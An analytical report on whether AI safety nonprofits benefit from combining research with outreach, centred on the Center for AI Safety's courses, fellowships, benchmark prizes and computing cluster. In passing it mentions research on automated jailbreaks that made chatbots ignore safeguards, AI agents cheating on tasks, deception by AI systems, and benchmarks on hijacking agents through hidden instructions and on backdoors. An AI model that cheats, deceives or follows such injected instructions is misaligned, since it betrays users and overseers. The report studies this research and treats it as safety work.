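# AI safety organizations that combine research with outreach and field-building

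## Field-building, research, and the argument for combining them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers never intended. Much of the work is technical. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look inside neural networks to learn how they reach their answers, and design safeguards that should hold even when a model misbehaves. These researchers work in universities, at the companies that build the most capable models, and in small nonprofits. Several of the nonprofits also spend part of their money and staff time on getting more people to do the research.

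Field-building is the usual name for that effort. It means work meant to increase the number, skill or resources of people working on a problem, and it includes courses, workshops, fellowships and grants. Outreach is a wider term, for field-building together with public campaigning and communication. In-house research is research by an organization's own staff, as opposed to research that the organization funds, hosts or teaches. (The line is worth keeping in view, since an organization that hosts visiting fellows can easily list their papers next to those of its staff.)

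The main cases are four organizations that have combined research with outreach. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, publishes research and has run courses, fellowships and a free computing cluster for outside researchers. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, and has run intensive training for newcomers. FAR.AI has a research team, holds workshops and makes grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the four, spent most of its history on mathematical research and has since turned largely to public campaigning. For comparison, the report also covers two training programmes that don't have their own research teams. ARENA teaches the engineering skills that safety research needs, and MATS pairs trainees with established researchers as mentors.

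Field-building appeals to researchers because a year of teaching can lead to more research than a year spent doing research. If a researcher spends a year teaching twenty people, and two of them go on to ten-year research careers they would not otherwise have had, that year has produced twenty years of research instead of one. The gain depends almost entirely on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme, which is hard to observe. A programme whose students were all going to become researchers anyway has added very little.

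### The meta trap

Worries about this kind of multiplication are older than most AI safety programmes. They come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and argument, how people can do the most good with their money and careers. AI safety has drawn many of its staff and much of its funding from this movement. Effective altruists distinguish object-level work, which addresses a problem directly, from meta work, which aims to get others to do object-level work or to do it better. In 2015 Peter Hurford, who donated to meta charities and continued to do so, warned of a "meta trap", in which a movement can become very good at growing without getting better at solving the problems it set out to solve.

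Part of the argument is about probability. Hurford described a plan to pay someone to find mentors for new university groups. The groups would recruit students, who would graduate, earn money, and give it to effective charities. Each step multiplies the possible benefit, but any step can fail, and then the later ones do not matter.

A similar plan in AI safety might have five steps. An organizer creates a course that teaches the right things, student groups adopt it and attract able people, those people finish it, they find research jobs, and their research makes some AI system safer than it would otherwise have been. If each step has an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole plan has a 0.8^5, or about 33%, chance of working. That chance would be 59% with 90% at each step, and under 8% with 60%.

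Hurford thought that people overestimate the chances of detailed plans for growth, because each extra step makes the story more convincing even though it makes the outcome less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same mistake when they described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, but it cannot be more probable, because everyone who fits it also fits the first.

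A plan with a one-in-three chance of success can still be worth choosing. If success would do ten times as much good as working on the problem directly, the plan is worth more than three times as much on average. But each added step must increase the benefit enough to offset its risk of failure. A step with an 80% chance of success, for example, has to multiply the benefit by more than 1.25. Hurford accepted that meta work could have the highest expected value, and asked for more scrutiny the further a plan was from its final effect.

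The other part of the argument concerns what recruits go on to do. Hurford had once joked about a student club whose meetings dealt only with advertising the club and keeping its members. A movement can drift towards this unintentionally. If student groups teach that starting student groups is the best use of a person's time, the most able members will do that, and recruitment will never lead to object-level work. Hurford also thought that meta work let people put off deciding which object-level problems mattered, although nobody can judge a training programme without some opinion about what the training is for. One proposed remedy was for more people in the movement to have a real stake in object-level work. Hurford planned to split donations evenly between meta and object-level work.

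### GiveWell, before and after 2017

As an example of growth without a trap, Hurford pointed to GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors. GiveWell (2014) had reported that proactive marketing contributed little to its growth. Much of its best publicity came from enthusiasts who had sought it out, many of whom had first taken a long time to check its work. Its staff had given roughly 50 to 100 talks at companies, universities and conferences, but GiveWell found that few donors had come to it that way. Hurford concluded that doing object-level work very well might be among the best ways to grow a movement.

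Three years later, GiveWell's *Update on our work on outreach* (2017) described outreach as "now a major organizational priority". GiveWell had long put research first because it thought the quality of its recommendations limited its impact more than outreach did, but it no longer thought so. It spent about $200,000 and a good deal of staff time on outreach in 2017, and estimated that this work would bring its recommended charities an additional $2.5 million to $5.9 million, or roughly $12 to $30 for each dollar spent, not counting staff time. Over the next two years GiveWell hired a head of growth, a director of development and a director of marketing.

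The later figures are consistent with the earlier ones, but they undermine the general rule that people come to good work and not to marketing. A better reading is that advertising worked because, by 2017, GiveWell had ten years of published research to advertise. GiveWell's outreach brought donors to its research, so the research was the product. An AI safety course is a separate product from the papers of the people who run it, and it could be poor even if the papers are excellent. GiveWell's history is therefore good evidence that research attracts people, but it can't show whether research improves what an organization then teaches them.

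### Replies, and a longer list of worries

Todd (2015), of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, soon replied to Hurford. *Why we need more meta* accepted the arguments but rejected the conclusion that many readers had drawn from them. Todd argued that the present balance mattered, since everybody already agreed that a movement should not be all meta. Todd put meta work at less than 5% of effective altruism's resources. In 2014, about $40 million had followed GiveWell's recommendations, while a couple of million had been spent on meta activities. Todd guessed that the right share was 10% to 20%. On these numbers, if the whole movement adopted Hurford's even split, it would do ten times as much meta work.

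The disagreement was partly about what "meta work" meant. Todd included research into which charities are best, whereas Hurford was mostly worried about the promotion of effective altruism in general. Hurford also replied that the warning was meant for readers of the movement's online forum, who were much keener on meta work than the movement's spending suggested. The percentages describe a movement that in 2014 spent most of its money on things like malaria nets, so they are not a sound basis for a ratio in AI safety.

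Stefan Schubert, another member of the movement, disagreed with Hurford more deeply. Schubert argued that people are biased against meta work because they can see the effects of object-level work. Before the Scientific Revolution, most people grew food. Since then, more and more people have worked on growing food better, or on improving the skills of those who do, and progress has been much faster. Schubert granted that object-level work helps with recruiting because it is easier to explain to a stranger, but expected further examples to add little once a movement had a few good ones. If that is right, an organization that wants research mainly to attract recruits needs only a small amount of it.

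The fullest list of worries came a year later, from someone who helped to coordinate local effective altruism groups. Shah (2016), in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, did not want less money for meta work, and was not much troubled by the idea of a movement that recruits only recruiters, since the chain nearly always ends in some object-level work. The danger was that the work at the end would be much smaller than everyone believed. If each organization in a chain overestimates its own effect, the errors multiply. (An overestimate of a quarter at each of five links makes the final figure three times too high.)

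Metrics make this worse. Suppose a central team wants more large local groups, and each group wants more people to sign a pledge to give to charity. The team may count a group as large if it holds big speaker events for students with a passing interest. The group may use free food and some social pressure to collect pledges from people who soon drop out. Both metrics would improve even though very little had changed. Shah did not think things were this bad, though weaker versions seemed believable to him.

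Several organizations can also each claim full credit for the same good. In Shah's example, a woman named Alice meets effective altruism through a local group, attends a workshop, starts a company on the advice of a careers charity and signs two pledges. Suppose the five organizations involved each spent $1,000 on Alice, and she did an extra $2,000 of good that would not have happened without every one of them. Each can truthfully report two dollars of good for every dollar spent, though together they spent $5,000 to get $2,000. Todd replied that credit can add up to more than 100%, and Shah agreed, adding that this was how every organization could pass its own test while the group as a whole wasted money. In the same way, if an AI safety researcher took an online course, then a bootcamp, then a mentored fellowship and then a grant, each organization involved could claim full credit for the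 researcher's work. Such programmes also ask working researchers for an hour or two of help at a time, and probably few of them count those hours among the resources they use.

Shah also offered a partial answer to the argument from chains. An organization that supports many groups does not depend on any one of them. If ten student groups follow the five-step plan using the same course, and the course is sound, each group has a 41% chance of completing the other four steps. If their outcomes are independent, at least one group will almost certainly succeed. But the course still has only an 80% chance of being sound, so the overall chance of any group succeeding is just under 80%. Ten attempts remove nearly all of the risk except the part they share. In a training programme, the shared part is the syllabus and the standard for choosing applicants, and a mistake in either affects every group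 and cohort.

One reader of Shah's post argued that a community may learn more from object-level work than from promoting itself. In the reader's view, feedback on such work is often better, the contacts are more useful, and deep knowledge of one field may be the best way to get better at understanding the world in general. The reader asked whether it would be better, ten years on, for the movement to consist of people with ten years' experience of promoting it or of a biologist, a computer scientist and a lawyer.

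### Student groups in 2022

Todd had also asked Shah for a detailed case that these were real problems and not just possible ones. The closest thing to one came from university groups in 2022. A Stanford student with a summer grant for full-time organizing, writing as emma-w1, argued in *Community builders spend too much time community building* that more than 60% of student organizers spent over 70% to 80% of their effective altruism time on marketing, which in the post included routine operations work. The student also argued that the most able members stopped learning about the problems because they became organizers, and that new members copied them. Outsiders, according to the post, came to see the group as something like a pyramid scheme.

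The post acknowledges that this evidence is weak. The percentages came from informal conversations in which organizers spent about five minutes on an estimate. Other guesses from the same period about the share of young, committed members who worked on building the movement ranged from a fifth to a half, and were also based on personal acquaintance.

The comments on the post are at least as useful as its numbers. One reader suspected that funders had rewarded groups for the number of highly engaged members they produced, which would push any group towards marketing. Shah had a similar worry about metrics, but this reader named funders as the possible cause. Another asked people to imagine two student groups with identical websites. The organizers of one had done internships, published a paper on poverty or written about animal welfare, while the organizers of the other had done nothing similar.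 The commenter thought the second group would attract people who like organizing, and that each intake might be a little worse than the last. But another commenter recalled that the organizers who had brought in the most people had often made the group their main occupation outside their studies, and had done little object-level work.

### The discipline view

People who favour combining research with outreach think that in-house research corrects what an organization teaches, whom it picks and which programmes it keeps. This claim, the discipline view, needs a mechanism, and its supporters can point to several.

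Researchers know which skills the work requires. Someone who has just spent a month finding out why an experiment failed knows which parts of the standard syllabus helped and which never came up. AI methods change so quickly that a course that was current two years ago may now teach techniques nobody uses, and people who do research will notice this sooner than people who only teach.

Researchers can also judge candidates. A selective programme has to choose a few people from many applicants, most of whom have not done any research yet. Good grades and enthusiasm are easy to see, but it takes more experience to tell whether an applicant's failed attempt at a problem was a sensible thing to try. Strong applicants are also judging the programme. They ask follow-up questions, and they may lose interest if the person they are talking to knows less than they do.

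The staff of an ordinary training programme learn about its graduates from a satisfaction survey and perhaps a list of the jobs they took, which are the sort of measures that Shah expected people to game. A research organization that hires some of its own graduates also finds out what they cannot do. When its researchers have to help these new colleagues with things the course was supposed to cover, they will find it hard to keep believing flattering statistics about the programme.

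Finally, research can show that a method does not work. If a team teaches a technique in the spring and finds in the autumn that it gives misleading answers, the team should change the next course. This is perhaps the strongest of the mechanisms and also the most demanding, because it works only if staff study what the course teaches and the people who run the course hear about the result and act on it.

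All of these make particular steps in the five-step plan more likely to succeed. If contact with research raised the odds of two steps from 80% to 90%, the chance of overall success would rise from 33% to 41%. That gain has to outweigh the loss of the research time spent on teaching.

One proposal in the effective altruism community was that people who build communities for object-level work should spend at least a fifth of their time understanding what that work needs, by doing it or by reading and talking to those who do. Its proposer admitted that the figure was a guess. The proposal made an exception for professional event staff and others in similar roles, as long as they did not decide what kinds of programme to run. That exception seems right, since the discipline view requires only that whoever decides what to teach and whom to admit be close to research.

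### The shared-budget view

In a hypothetical nonprofit, the research and programmes teams share a director, a website and funders. The programmes team writes its syllabus from published papers and hires outside teaching assistants, and a senior researcher gives the opening talk. Research and outreach share a budget and reputation but have little influence on each other. On the shared-budget view, most combined organizations are like this. Their annual reports would look much the same if the discipline view were true.

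The case for this view starts from the claim that the relevant knowledge is easy to get. A programme manager can ask researchers what they need, which may take only a few hours a month. AI safety teams have told grantmakers for years that they want to hire clever, hard-working people who understand the goal and are very good at something like mathematics or computer science. That answer has changed little over time and hardly depends on the research agenda. If it is that stable, an organization does not need its own research team to know it.

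Combining research with field-building also has drawbacks. A manager on a busy team may have only 30% to 60% of the week left for the main project after other duties, so spending a fifth of the week on research would take up between a third and two thirds of that time. Teaching and event planning also require different skills from research, and a good researcher may have neither.

Closeness to research can even do harm. Researchers tend to believe in the approach they chose, so a training programme they run may teach it too much and admit applicants who already like it. The organization may then hire its own graduates and take their agreement as confirmation that the approach is right. A programme with no research team has no approach of its own to defend and can recruit mentors who disagree with one another.

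Organizations also have many reasons to combine research and field-building that don't involve correction. Papers make an organization's courses more credible, and a popular course makes the organization better known. A funder who trusts one side of the organization will consider a proposal from the other, and the two sides can share the rent.

Supporters of the discipline view reply that easily acquired knowledge has limits. A team asked whom it wants to hire will describe a good employee, but its answer won't reveal who could start a new team or which lines of research have too few people. The disagreement depends largely on how much detailed knowledge the decisions require. An afternoon of phone calls is enough to decide whether to advertise a course to mathematics students. Deciding which of two promising applicants to admit, or whether a technique still deserves a week of the syllabus,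 requires much more. So the discipline view should hold best for small, advanced, selective programmes and worst for broad introductory courses, and both views could be true of different programmes in one organization.

### When recruiting shapes the research

Field-building could also harm research. Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, argued that student groups trying to engage as many new people as possible were damaging good reasoning and other things that are hard to measure, and were driving away some of the people effective altruism most needed. Hawking objected to organizers who introduced newcomers to the ideas from a script and tracked them with customer-management software. Sceptical, independent-minded students will notice this and leave, and those are good qualities in a researcher.

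Hawking was writing about student groups, so applying the argument to research teams is an inference, though a small one. An organization that has promised places to thirty trainees needs thirty projects that beginners can finish in a summer, and may come to prefer research questions that divide up that way. One that depends on public attention has a reason to choose results that make good headlines. One that has built a course around a technique, or a campaign around a claim, has a reason to delay publishing evidence against it. Senior researchers who interview applicants and speak at events have less time for research. None of this requires dishonesty, and outsiders would find it hard to see, because there is no record of the research an organization did not do.

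### Five signs

The two views lead to different predictions about how an organization behaves, and outsiders can check some of them. Five observations would support the discipline view, and their absence would support the shared-budget view.

1. Researchers teach or select. Staff who do research also give the lessons, write the exercises or choose the participants. An opening lecture from a well-known name is not enough.
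2. Research findings change the content. A result, preferably one of the organization's own, leads to a change in what the programme teaches, and there is a date or a document to show it. Ordinary updating from the published literature does not count, because anyone can do that.
3. Graduates enter the organization's own research, as employees or as co-authors with its staff, so that the people who designed the training see how it turned out.
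4. Programmes end because of evidence and not only for lack of money. Someone looked at what a programme achieved, found it wanting and stopped it while there were still funds to go on.
5. Research and outreach could not be funded apart without loss. If a donor paid for the two through separate organizations, at least one of them would get worse.

Some of these signs are stronger than others. It is easy to check whether staff researchers teach, but also easy for an organization to arrange this for appearances. Hiring graduates shows that a programme is a good recruiting channel for the organization that runs it, which is useful even if nobody revises the course afterwards. A syllabus change that follows from a research result is much harder to explain on the shared-budget view, and so is the closure of a programme that still had money.

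Every sign also needs a comparison. A training programme without a research team can bring in outside researchers to teach and select participants. If it does so as much as the combined organizations do, then their in-house research does not make the difference. The test of separate funding is the hardest to apply, because the two halves of combined organizations have mostly not been separated. But organizations do sometimes close one half of their work or hand a programme over to a new group, and it is then possible to check whether the remaining half got worse.

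## The Center for AI Safety's courses, fellowships and free computing

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), has a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, and is an author of all nine recent papers that CAIS features on its website. He also designed or wrote most of what CAIS teaches, so if the center's own research improves its outreach, it probably does so mainly through him.

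Much of the technical research consists of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, and methods for attacking and defending those systems. The first item in the Center for AI Safety's (2023) review of the year was a method for automatically writing text that makes chatbots ignore their safeguards. It worked on GPT-4, Claude and other leading models of the time. A year later, the Center for AI Safety (2024) highlighted "circuit breakers", a defence that interrupts a model when it starts producing harmful output. Entrants in a prize competition needed about 20,000 attempts to get past it. Papers from 2026 measure how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, and whether models behave as though some experiences are good or bad for them. CAIS also publishes conceptual work, such as an overview of catastrophic risks.

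### The ML Safety Scholars

CAIS's teaching began with an online course on the safety of machine learning (ML), in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Hendrycks spent eight months on it. CAIS wrote in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* that it made the course because no existing one introduced students to safety research based on ML experiments, and none had the lectures, readings and assignments that a university would expect. Most introductions also assumed that readers were already open to the idea that AI could threaten human existence, which many ML researchers were not.

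The syllabus closely follows Hendrycks's own research. It covers the same four topics as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper on which he was lead author: robustness (whether a system still works in unusual conditions or under attack), monitoring (how to notice that something is wrong), alignment (whether the system pursues the goals its developers intended) and systemic safety (how to make the system's surroundings safer, for instance through better cyber defence). The course also borrows from safety engineering in older industries. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review by an oil and gas engineer with no machine learning experience, praised that approach in particular.

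In the summer of 2022 CAIS built a ten-week online programme, ML Safety Scholars, around the course. Most students were undergraduates, and the programme paid them $4,500 each, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project. More than 450 people applied and just over 100 got places. Woodside, who managed the programme, wrote a long and unusually frank report on it soon afterwards.

The schedule began with two weeks on machine learning and three on deep learning, the branch of the field that uses large neural networks. This part relied on public lectures and assignments from universities such as MIT and Michigan, and it took up well over half of the teaching time. Hendrycks's safety course was supposed to fill the next three weeks, before the project, but deep learning took longer than planned and most students spent only about two weeks on safety.

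CAIS's researchers did little of the day-to-day teaching. Woodside hired teaching assistants for their knowledge of machine learning and their teaching experience, and found good ones more easily than expected. The assistants held a total of 16 office hours a week, marked the assignments and ran the discussion sessions. Hendrycks worked closely with Woodside on the materials and policies and was one of seven guest speakers. Partway through, at Hendrycks's suggestion, students began to read research papers, summarize them, and find a real strength and weakness in each. The exercise became one of the most popular parts of the programme, and many students wrote that papers no longer intimidated them. It is a small example of what the discipline view predicts, since Hendrycks knew from experience that researchers need this skill, although most computer science professors could have made the same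 suggestion.

Sixty-three students graduated and 41 dropped out. The most common reasons for leaving were personal, family or health problems (13 students) and wanting to spend the time on other things (12). Eight left because the work was harder or took longer than they had expected. The application had asked whether they had 30 to 40 hours a week to spare, but many thought this was an exaggeration.

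Forty-four graduates said the programme had made them see AI safety as a more important problem, and one said the opposite. Nearly half of the graduates reported working more than 30 hours a week. All of them answered the survey because CAIS required it before paying the last part of the stipend. The 41 people who had left the programme did not take the survey.

It is much harder to tell what the graduates would have done otherwise. Two thirds had already read a book on AI safety, and 90% already had some contact with the field or with effective altruism. All the course materials were free online. Woodside knew this, and argued that the programme added structure, help and money for people who would otherwise have had to study alone. Most graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend. That is decent evidence that CAIS caused them to spend a summer on machine learning, but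 it does not show whether the summer changed their careers.

Woodside identified many faults. There were too few assistants to lead the discussion groups, and students in some groups kept their cameras and microphones off. Assignments were due a week after the material they covered, so many students started everything a week late. CAIS was at first reluctant to grant extensions, and Woodside suspected that this led some students to quit or cheat. Staff suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two of them seemed to have enrolled intending to copy everything and collect the stipend. Some students could not program well enough. Women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times men's (80% confidence interval 2.6 to 12), and Woodside regretted not following up more with students who fell behind. Woodside also thought the readings should have included more arguments against worrying about AI.

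Nearly all of these are faults of administration or teaching. Experience as a university lecturer would probably have helped more in foreseeing them than expertise in AI safety. The missing counterarguments may be an exception, and they fit the sceptics' worry that researchers teach their own outlook too readily.

Woodside also checked whether anything known in advance about the programme's students predicted their grades. Among graduates, grades had no significant relation to earlier machine learning courses, advanced mathematics, or various factors in the staff's analysis of the applications. Nor did these factors predict who would drop out. The test was weak, because the group was small and CAIS had already rejected three quarters of the applicants. Even so, the result does not support the idea that people close to research can spot the best beginners from an application form.

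Woodside wrote that the real test would be later surveys of what the students were doing, and he planned the first for spring 2023. CAIS does not appear to have published one, so its best-documented course has good records of who took part and what they thought of it, but not of how many became researchers.

### Shorter courses for a wider public

CAIS did not run the Scholars programme again. In September 2022 it offered places on an abridged version, Introduction to ML Safety, in *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*. The course lasted eight weeks, took at least five hours a week and paid $1,000 to those who finished and were eligible to work in the United States. Applicants had to know deep learning already, so CAIS dropped the five weeks of borrowed lectures. Every discussion group now had a paid leader. Woodside had recommended group leaders and more time for safety, so CAIS had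 evidently learned from its first attempt.

Hendrycks designed the new course and taught it mostly through recordings, while outside facilitators met with the students. Facilitators needed a strong background in deep learning and had to have taken a basic course in AI safety. CAIS warned them that they might have to learn much of the content shortly before each session. In 2023, two more online groups brought in about 100 students, researchers and engineers, still using the previous year's curriculum. Recording lectures is an easy way to spread a researcher's knowledge, but students can't ask a recording follow-up questions, and lectures have to be re-recorded to stay current.

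The next course was for people with no technical background. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) draws on safety engineering, the study of complex systems and the theory of collective action, which explains how people or companies can each act sensibly and together produce a result none of them wanted. Taylor & Francis published the textbook in December 2024, and 240 people joined the online course based on it that year. CAIS now advertises the course as "training 1000+ future AI safety leaders". "Leaders" is a generous description, and the count of people trained doesn't show how many finished the course or whether any of them changed what they work on.

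Edson (2025), in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, sought political scientists through the mailing list of a European academic association for a course group that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. The course would take them about five hours a week for 13 weeks, or around 65 hours in total. A scholar of international relations who takes it may bring useful knowledge to the field, and has probably never heard of the recruiting channels that led students to the Scholars programme.

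CAIS also offers an online course, *Introduction to AI Safety*, with Coursera. It covers what drives AI development, the main risks and how to govern them. The risks it names include malicious use, competitive pressures and loss of control, which closely match three of the four categories in a 2023 overview of catastrophic risks that Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues. The fourth category was accidents within organizations. The textbook also follows the overview in treating competition between AI developers as a collective action problem.

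Each course takes its framework from CAIS's own papers, although the courses' audience has moved away from CAIS's technical research. CAIS's engineers could have judged what the Scholars needed to learn, because those students might have become their colleagues. The engineers are less able to judge what a political scientist needs, though CAIS's conceptual researchers may do better.

### Fellowships and prizes

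In 2023 CAIS hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months. They wrote 21 papers, on subjects such as whether AI systems would seek power and whether they could have moral status. They also started three workshops at philosophy conferences and a special issue of a journal, which received more than 30 submissions and suggests that other philosophers became interested too. This is a lot of work for seven months, but trained academics would have written papers on something anyway, so the fellowship may mainly have changed their subject.

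The philosophers also had direct contact with CAIS's research, and one of them, Simon Goldstein, wrote a survey of deception by AI systems with Hendrycks and three others. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* now lists the philosophy fellowship among past projects, and CAIS does not seem to have explained why the fellowship ended. A three-month AI and Society Fellowship, for which applications closed in March 2026, has since covered a similar subject, with more emphasis on institutions and policy. It is too early to judge its results.

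CAIS's smaller offers include a $2,000 scholarship for students who have found a mentor for safety research. This leaves the hardest part of selecting students to the mentor.

The largest prize scheme was SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks that ran from March 2024 to April 2025. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funded the $250,000 in prizes. Under the rules in the Center for AI Safety's *$250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*, each benchmark had to separate safety clearly from capabilities. If more capable models always score higher on a test, it might only measure capabilities, and a company could then present gains in capabilities as gains in safety.

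A CAIS paper from the summer of 2024 addressed the same idea and found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general abilities. The programme's rule came before the paper, so this is not a clear example of research changing a programme, although work on the paper may already have been under way. Most likely, Hendrycks and colleagues already held this view and put it into both.

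Nearly 100 entries arrived. The Center for AI Safety announced the results in its newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Three entries won $50,000 each. One tests how well models can hack, another tests whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads, and the third deals with hidden "backdoors" that make a model misbehave when it encounters a trigger. Five more won $20,000 each. Some winners measure a model's abilities, such as correcting errors in biology lab protocols, which can be reasonable if the aim is to find out how dangerous the model is.

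It is unclear how many of these benchmarks exist because of the prizes. A team could submit any paper published after the competition opened, including one it had been writing for a year. By the time of the awards, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic had already used the winning hacking test. The prize may have brought good work more attention, but it can't be why these organizations adopted the test.

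### What the computing cluster lends, and to whom

Experiments on large AI models require many graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. AI companies have huge numbers of GPUs, while a university group may have only a few. CAIS opened a computing cluster in February 2023 to narrow this gap. It offers time on the cluster for free, and a small team helps people use it.

CAIS has said that the cluster has 256 Nvidia A100 processors, a model introduced in 2020, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. By November 2023 about 200 people were using the cluster for 63 projects, so an even split would have given each project about four processors. That is enough to run and adjust models of moderate size, but far too few to train a leading one. Nvidia has since released much faster chips, and AI companies have bought them in large numbers, so the gap that the cluster was meant to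 narrow has grown even if the number of processors has stayed the same.

Users connect over the internet and submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that decides whose work runs on which processors. Before they can get access, a principal investigator, usually the professor who leads a research group, has to contact an administrator, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Getting Started* guide.

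Access to the computing cluster has narrowed. Anyone could apply through the Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* form, but places were mainly for professors because capacity was limited. CAIS later closed the form, and by 2025 it was accepting new outside requests only from researchers who already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. It still lists the cluster as an active project.

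CAIS has also changed how it picks projects. It refers applicants to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and its own course for suitable topics, and may consider other subjects if applicants can show how they would make machine learning safer. When any professor could apply, CAIS staff had to decide which projects should get computing time, and research experience would have helped them decide. Now Schmidt Sciences makes the first and probably most important selection. This saves CAIS work and is hard to object to if Schmidt Sciences chooses well, but a grant committee and a commercial cloud provider could do much the same without a research team.

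### What 109 papers can show

The cluster had supported 32 papers by November 2023. By the end of 2024, CAIS counted about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from that year, with more than 4,000 citations. These seem to be the latest totals it has published.

The cluster evidently serves mostly outsiders, judging by a list CAIS has published of research done with it. Of the list's 53 entries, 52 name their authors, and Hendrycks appears in eight. CAIS also counts a ninth entry as its own work, on the automatic attack that defeated chatbots' safeguards, though it does not name Hendrycks. CAIS's share is therefore nine out of 52, or about 17%. The true share is probably a little higher, because other CAIS staff may appear in entries that Hendrycks did not join. The list is also neither complete nor a random sample of the 109.

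Some of those outsiders use it a lot. David Wagner, a professor of computer security at Berkeley, appears in six entries, and David Bau of Northeastern University, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, appears in five. The subjects range from making a language model forget something to detecting malicious Android apps. The list also shows some collaboration. Wagner and Hendrycks, for example, were both authors of one of the papers.

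All four technical papers that CAIS put first in its 2023 research review are also on the cluster's list. CAIS can fairly describe these papers both as its own research and as research that the cluster supported, but a donor who adds the two lists together will count them twice.

The larger problem is that a count of papers includes those that would have been published without the cluster. Suppose a laboratory with access to the cluster publishes four papers, and would otherwise have published three, using the university's computers and somewhat smaller models. The cluster has then added one paper and perhaps improved three others, but the count is four. Professors at Berkeley, Stanford and Cambridge publish often. If CAIS chooses the most productive applicants, as is sensible, it will also choose those who would have published the most without its help.

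In a 2023 survey, CAIS asked laboratories what difference the cluster had made. Of those that replied, 70% said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had sped up their work considerably. These answers are better evidence than the number of papers, because they address what would have happened without the cluster. But CAIS did not report how many laboratories replied, and people who want to keep a free service have a reason to praise it. "Current scope" is also vague. A laboratory could truthfully give that answer if, without the cluster, it would have tested three models instead of five.

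Schmidt Sciences, CAIS and the researcher's university can each list the same paper, so credit overlaps much as Shah described. Dividing any one organization's spending by the number of papers it lists therefore doesn't give the cost of a paper.

Citation counts have different faults. The 109 papers average about 37 citations each, but a few famous papers, which may well include CAIS's own, can account for most of the total. Researchers also cite work because it is recent or convenient, or because they think it is wrong.

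Because places are limited, CAIS could test the cluster's effect better by comparing the groups it admitted with similar groups that narrowly missed out. It could look at what each group published over the next two years, including the subjects and the size of the models used. If the rejected groups wrote nearly as many safety papers, the cluster mainly saved professors money, but if they gave up safety research for other subjects, it did much more than that. The comparison would be imperfect, since the better applicants presumably got in, but it would be better evidence than further growth in the number of papers.

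### How CAIS does on the five signs

CAIS only partly meets the test of whether researchers teach or select participants, and almost entirely because of Hendrycks. He designed the technical course, recorded its lectures and wrote the textbook, so a working researcher decided what to teach. Researchers had less contact with students, since hired assistants and facilitators did most of the teaching. Schmidt Sciences now makes the first selection for the cluster.

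CAIS's papers have shaped its programmes, but there is no clear case of a research finding that changed what it teaches. One scheme from 2021 supplied the outline of the technical course and the list of suitable topics for the cluster, and three of its four headings reappeared as categories in SafeBench. That scheme expressed a view Hendrycks already held. CAIS does not seem to have published an example of a lesson it dropped or rewrote because its own experiments showed it was wrong. The changes it made after the Scholars programme came from students' complaints and Woodside's experience, not from its research.

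Some participants went on to work with CAIS's researchers. Goldstein did so through the philosophy fellowship, and a few users of the cluster wrote papers with Hendrycks. The Center for AI Safety's *Work overview* also lists Woodside as an author of a 2023 benchmark that tests whether AI agents behave ethically while pursuing a goal, but Woodside had run the Scholars programme, not taken it as a student. The 63 graduates would be the best evidence, but CAIS has published no record of which of them joined its projects.

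The end of the Scholars programme comes closest to a closure based on evidence. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, an analysis that used models built for CAIS, lists the programme as discontinued and says Introduction to ML Safety was expected to be better value. That is a good reason to stop, but money may have been another. The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had paid for the stipends and other costs, and FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. CAIS had announced the shorter course two months earlier, so the change of format was not a response to the bankruptcy. The decision not to hold another full summer programme in 2023 is harder to interpret, because by then the original funder no longer existed.

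The courses could probably survive being funded separately from CAIS's research. Their lectures are public, a commercial publisher sells the textbook, and outside facilitators have already led the groups. Woodside ran the first half of the Scholars programme on a personal grant from another fund and became a CAIS employee only for the second. The courses would, however, lose Hendrycks's time when they needed a new edition. The case for funding the cluster separately is less clear. CAIS's researchers share the machines with outsiders, so one group can use processors that another leaves idle, and people who run large experiments themselves are likely to notice quickly when something is broken. Two separate organizations could also get these benefits by sharing a building.

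## The Center for AI Safety's estimates of what its programmes achieve

In July 2023 CAIS published estimates of how much safety research seven field-building programmes would produce, along with the code for the models behind them. Five of the programmes were its own. CAIS had commissioned the models to help it choose between programmes, and it encouraged other organizations to reuse the code or publish rival models.

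The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) evaluated its courses and events as a researcher should test a new method. It defined a measure, compared the programmes with an alternative, and checked whether the results held under different settings. One would expect this if in-house research makes outreach more rigorous. CAIS suspected that few others did the same, but it lacked data on what participants went on to do. It called the analysis "a starting point for discussion, not a final verdict", and did not necessarily endorse every number. Hendrycks gave general guidance early on and made a few checks later.

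### The quality-adjusted research year

CAIS measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability among machine learning researchers. The scientist is at peak productivity, does the work now, stays in AI, and studies a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). A year of work that differs from this standard can count for more or less than one QARY, depending on how it differs.

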